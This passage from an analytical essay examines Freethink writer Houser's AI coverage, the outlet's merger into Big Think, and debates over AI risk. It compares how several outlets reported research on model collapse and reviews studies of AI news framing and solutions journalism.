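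Krishnan's other evidence can also be challenged. The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 US executive order that required developers of larger models to report to the government. It was not a prediction that models just above that threshold would cause disaster. The world may have survived nuclear weapons partly because worried people negotiated treaties and installed safeguards. If so, von Neumann's example supports taking warnings seriously.

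The shift in mood is now out of date too. Krishnan attributes it largely to disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, though he thought the model was amazing. The mathematical results of 2026 have made a slowdown much harder to believe in, and AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, which is how the feared cycle of self-improvement would begin.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* is about the people who warn of AI's dangers. Freethink's page *Nirit Weiss-Blatt* describes the article's author as a communication researcher who also writes the newsletter AI Panic. She argues that two communities have shaped the discussion of AI risk: rationalists, who try to reason more accurately, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time. News outlets that quote predictions of catastrophe rarely mention either community,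 and she thinks they should.

This is a reasonable request for disclosure. Effective altruist donors have paid for a large part of AI safety research and advocacy, and readers should know that, just as they should know who invests in an AI company. But knowing where an argument came from doesn't settle whether it is correct. Many people who take the risk seriously also come from outside these movements, including the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Long before either movement existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might outsmart people, and another Freethink article calls him "the original alarmist" for it.

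Weiss-Blatt has since gone further than asking for disclosure. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she objects to a documentary that places Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and she describes Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write some, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than 20 years. Her claim that the press is full of doom is also disputed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research suggesting that AI coverage is mostly led by the industry.

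Freethink's range was wider than these two essays suggest. In a Freethink interview that Big Think's *Artificial Intelligence* page also carries, Gary Marcus argues that the present AI environment is failing consumers and society but that there is still time to change course. The summary of an article on a "digital cold war" is more ominous: militaries have always used technology, but "truly intelligent AI, let alone a superintelligence, is a different beast entirely." Houser's own 2024 article on the Pentagon contains nothing as ominous. Nothing connects her to either the cold war article or the Marcus interview.

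### The end of Freethink as a separate publication

The company dropped the Freethink name in stages. As Freethink Media, it published Freethink, with "news from the frontiers of a changing world," and Big Think, with lessons from prominent thinkers. In 2025, renamed Big Think Media, it still used both descriptions. One page from that year has the same passage twice, once beginning "At Big Think, we believe" and once "At Freethink, we believe." By 2026 only Big Think was left.

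By August 2025, Future Explored had gone from weekly to monthly. Freethink was still publishing after GPT-5 came out that month, and by November Houser was writing for Big Think's newsletter. The company seems to have folded Freethink into Big Think rather than sold it, since Big Think kept Houser's Freethink stories, including one that still advertises "Freethink's weekly countdown of the biggest space news." There is no known announcement of a merger or closure, so the exact date of the change is uncertain.

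Big Think's 2026 mission page is blunter than Freethink's old statement about inspiring people. Big Think writes, "This is not a home for doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls." It also promises to confront daunting challenges with "a bias toward solutions" and says the future "isn't something to fear."

In discussions of AI, "doomer" is the usual insult for people who expect catastrophe, though the page doesn't apply the word to AI in particular. Some of these people have proposed solutions, such as a pause in development, so a bias toward solutions wouldn't by itself exclude them, but the sentence about doomers might. That sentence also fits badly with the promise on the page to be "open, not certain," because an editor who is uncertain about the future can't rule out in advance that the pessimists are right.

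The page lists Houser as managing editor, below Stephen Johnson, the executive editor. The first person listed under editorial leadership is Sean McVey, the publisher and the company's chief marketing officer. Nothing indicates who wrote the page, and it is no better evidence of Houser's opinions than Freethink's mission was.

In practice, the site has published more varied views. Big Think's AI section includes an interview with Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* and argues that both sides of the AI debate help make AI seem inevitable and all-powerful. Another writer suggests slowing the search for more powerful AI, and a third wants to move past the quarrel between "techno-optimists" and "doomers." The section's summaries of these pieces have no bylines, and nothing connects them to Houser.

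Houser's name appears on two posts that Big Think sent to newsletter subscribers in November 2025, one about books that changed the world and one launching a special issue, *The Engine of Progress*. The issue starts from the claim that humanity is better off than ever "by nearly all measures" and includes six writers from the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the study and pursuit of progress. If Weiss-Blatt's rule about disclosing movements is a good one, it should cover the progress movement too. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Jason Crawford, the institute's founder, discuss how much the movement shares with effective altruism, including its roots among Californian technologists and economists.

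Houser is not known to have written or commissioned any AI articles for Big Think in 2026. Her latest confirmed AI feature is the one about virtual cells. Big Think did plan a good deal of AI coverage for the year. The schedule it offered advertisers included issues on "The Philosophers of AI" in May, "Education in the AI Era" in August and "The Age of Robotics" in October. Big Think also invited sponsors to "Own the Conversation" with co-branded messages across an entire issue. The schedule lists no editors, so Houser's part in these issues is unknown.

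## Comparison with other outlets

Several outlets covered the same research on model collapse, the decline of AI models trained on other models' output, and interviewed some of the same people, so Houser's article can be compared fairly directly with other journalists' work. Freethink published Houser's article in the summer of 2024, soon after a study of the problem appeared in Nature. The company later republished it on Big Think as *“Model collapse” threatens to kill progress on generative AIs*.

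### The Nature study

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained a new model on the artificial text, used it to generate another dataset, and continued to a ninth generation.

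By then, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits in various colors. The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on real Wikipedia articles had cut it from 115 to 34. For later models trained only on artificial text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. They performed much worse, but still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the original model had before that training. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

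The main cause is sampling. Suppose one cat in 1,000 is hairless, and a model that has learned this writes 1,000 descriptions of cats. The chance that none of them is hairless is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model will learn that hairless cats don't exist. If a few do appear, the next model learns whatever share they happened to have, and its own descriptions could also leave them out by chance. The chance that hairless cats have disappeared permanently is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

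If each round also includes 100 descriptions of real cats, a hairless one will turn up in roughly one round in ten, so hairless cats may disappear for a while but can always come back.

### Four accounts of the same problem

Science News also covered the Nature paper soon after it came out, in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, followed with a longer feature. The Atlantic had covered an earlier version of the research in June 2023, in *AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself*, after the team released it as a preprint that May.

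| Outlet and headline | Stated danger | Outside researchers | Remedies | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser: "'Model collapse' threatens to kill progress on generative AIs" | Stalled progress, biased and flawed output | Two, quoted from other publications | Detection tools, labels, checking synthetic data | Nobody knows what will work |
| Science News: "Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea" | Nonsense, bias, less diverse writing | One | Tracking data, keeping human text, protecting rare cases | Ordinary users are unlikely to notice |
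| The Atlantic: "AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself" | Broken models, subtle bias that spreads to people | Two | Filtering, more representative data | No company would release a collapsed model |
| Communications of the ACM: "The Collapse of GPT" | Gibberish, slower improvement, erasure of minorities | Four | Rating and selecting synthetic data | Synthetic data usually joins human data and doesn't replace it |

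Houser's alarming headline presents AI's progress as under threat. In 2023, a year earlier, The Atlantic used the same frame in stronger words, and Scientific American asked what "a hapless machine-learning engineer" should do about the threat. On the day the Nature study appeared, Gizmodo told readers that models could "recursively destroy themselves." Freethink therefore shares the frame with other outlets, and it comes partly from the researchers, who wrote that developers must take model collapse seriously to keep benefiting from data scraped from the web.

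The articles differ more in whom they describe as being harmed. Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Science News that text reflecting how minority groups express themselves would appear less and less. In The Atlantic, the computer scientist Aditi Raghunathan worries about flaws too subtle for current tests to catch, and the article gives the example of gender bias in a tool that screens résumés. Houser also writes that synthetic data could make output more biased. Her example, from Emily Wenger of Duke University, is an image generator that draws too many Golden Retrievers and too few Petit Basset Griffon Vendéens, which explains the mechanism clearly but doesn't show how the bias could harm people.

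Houser interviewed Ilia Shumailov, the study's lead author, and took the views of two outside academics from other sources. Wenger had written about the study in Nature, and Jathan Sadowski of Monash University had spoken to the news agency AFP. Houser's article still includes a wider range of views than her GPT-4 launch report. Communications of the ACM has the best selection of outside sources, although two of the four, Sanmi Koyejo and Diyi Yang of Stanford, had co-written the main paper arguing that collapse is avoidable. The article doesn't mention that they co-wrote it.

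Houser does much of what solutions journalism requires when she discusses remedies. She points out that some AI text would slip past detectors and labels, and that human reviewers cost money. But she leaves out the most obvious remedy, keeping some of the real data, which is a strange omission for a publication that looks for solutions. The paper she was reporting on had evidence for this remedy, and Science News mentioned it in one sentence. The Atlantic also left it out, though the 2023 preprint already had the result, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*. Houser ends by writing that developers will need to find an answer "fast," and the "key takeaways" that Big Think added to its version contain no remedy.

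Shumailov and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the study, were calmer when they spoke to other outlets. Shumailov told Science News that AI companies check their data closely and would probably catch any problem early. Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse was important but not the imminent disaster some news coverage had described. Houser's article includes no similar reassurance, though Shumailov may not have offered her any.

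### Whether real data prevents collapse

Some of the best evidence against the headline was available before Houser wrote. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2024) pointed out that most earlier studies had assumed each model's output would replace all the older data, whereas in practice developers keep what they have and add to it. The team trained small language models on simple children's stories over several generations. Errors on test stories rose when new output replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the team added it to the old data. Errors still rose slowly in a model that generated faces, which also seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

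The team also explained the difference with a simple linear model. When new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. When data accumulates, the tenth generation's output is a tenth of the pool and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however long the process continues.

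*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), co-written by Yunzhen Feng, another of the researchers in the Communications of the ACM article, is more pessimistic. It showed that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Much of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Feng's group compared models trained on a mixture with models trained on the same amount of purely real data, and counted the shortfall in performance as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserved the term for errors that keep growing. A model trained on a mixture could easily be worse than one trained on pure human text and still never become useless.

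In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. They criticized Nature, Scientific American and the Wall Street Journal for amplifying the alarm, and concluded that catastrophic collapse is unlikely under realistic conditions. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, but don't know how many. Rylan Schaeffer and Koyejo worked on both this paper and the 2024 one, so the two are not independent confirmations.

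More independent support came in November 2026. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied developers who pool real and synthetic data without knowing which is which, as partly happens when anyone scrapes the web. They proved that the estimates still converge on the truth if every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small. Learning proceeds at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but slows increasingly as the synthetic share rises above half. The proof is about bell curves, which are much simpler than language, though an experiment with an image generator gave similar results.

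Real data protects rare cases less reliably. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of fresh real pictures of clothing and images from its previous version. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A developer who only counted bags would have missed the loss. The researchers used pools of 128 examples and studied the effect of deliberately disturbing some of the synthetic ones, so the 57% figure is of little use for estimating how fast a commercial model would suffer similar losses.

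Houser's headline has held up badly as a forecast. Developers were already using synthetic data to train leading models in 2024, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3, and generative AI has improved greatly since then. Her passage about the dogs has held up much better. It explains the loss of unusual cases well, and that remains a real problem, but the headline is about something else.

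### Futurism and Vox

Futurism, where Houser worked before Freethink, often puts harm in its AI headlines. *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming of Humans* (Landymore, 2026), published in August, covers the historian Jill Lepore's idea of an "artificial state," in which machines owned by corporations take over decisions from elected governments. In June 2025 the site published *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*. In November 2023 it revealed that Sports Illustrated had run articles under the names of writers who did not exist.

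These are examples, not a sample, but they show some strengths and weaknesses of a focus on harm. No company would have announced the Sports Illustrated story, so a reporter working mainly from product launches and new studies would never have found it. The Lepore article, however, is built around one person's remarks on another outlet's podcast. Houser's article on learning to code has the same weakness in the other direction, since it relies on the chief executive of a company that sells coding software. Landymore does include Lepore's point that the artificial state hasn't arrived yet, which readers might not guess from the headline.

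Futurism still advertises its newsletter as offering "can't-miss innovations from the bleeding edge of science and tech," a description that would also suit Freethink. Houser had left Futurism by 2020, well before ChatGPT was released, so its recent headlines don't show how she wrote there.

Vox has openly argued more than one side of the debate over existential risk. For example, Kelsey Piper wrote "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" in December 2018, and Sigal Samuel wrote "The case for slowing down AI" in March 2023. In April 2026, Vox published "No, AI is not the end of the world," which makes "the case for AI realism" in response to *The AI Doc*, the documentary that Weiss-Blatt also criticized.

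Like Freethink, whose mission reflects a belief in progress, Vox has an outlook. Piper and Samuel wrote for its Future Perfect section, which Vox started in 2018 under the influence of effective altruism. But Vox published both the argument for slowing AI down and an argument against predictions of doom, whereas Freethink's two most direct essays on existential risk, neither by Houser, were both skeptical of the risk.

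### Research on AI news and hopeful stories

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% concerned the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Houser's reliance on executives is therefore common in AI journalism and can't be attributed to Freethink's mission alone.

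Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho studied AI coverage in five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks, but were more specific about the risks. Houser tends to be more specific about the benefits. She describes imagined futures in detail, but may give the corresponding risk only a phrase such as "for better or worse."

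Both studies predate ChatGPT, and the balance has since changed. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analyzed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the chatbot's launch. Coverage rose tenfold, and writers linked AI more closely with danger.

Experiments on solutions journalism have mostly used stories about subjects other than AI. Karen McIntyre gave readers a story about a social problem with an effective solution, an ineffective one or none. People who read about the effective solution felt less negative and liked the article more, but they were no more likely to act or to intend to. In an earlier experiment by Alexander Curry and Keith Hammonds, with 755 American adults, readers of solutions stories more often said they felt better informed and wanted to get involved. Hammonds worked for the Solutions Journalism Network, which promotes the method. McIntyre's result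 is better evidence of whether these stories lead people to act, because it included what readers did as well as what they intended.

Hopeful coverage arguably corrects a bias toward negative news. Claire Robertson and colleagues studied more than 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%. An editor who needs clicks therefore has a reason to make the news sound worse than it is, and "threatens to kill progress" may be an example. Excessive gloom can also do harm. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting American media narratives about AI, warns that stories of doom could lead people to reject safe and useful applications in medicine and science.

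The argument against preferring solutions is that it filters out dangers that don't yet have one. Morris also warns that relentlessly positive stories can keep the public from criticizing AI or demanding rules for it. McIntyre's finding makes this more worrying. If a story about a solution leaves people feeling better but no more likely to act, it does little harm when the solution works, but readers may relax too early when it is unproven.

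The case for correcting a negative bias is weaker for AI than for most subjects. News outlets mostly ignore malaria until there is an outbreak, and few people are paid to promote malaria nets, so a hopeful story about the nets tells readers something new. AI companies have large publicity budgets and already supply many of the stories and sources in AI coverage. A reporter who wants to add something hopeful that readers wouldn't otherwise hear could cover the people trying to make AI safe and check whether their methods work.
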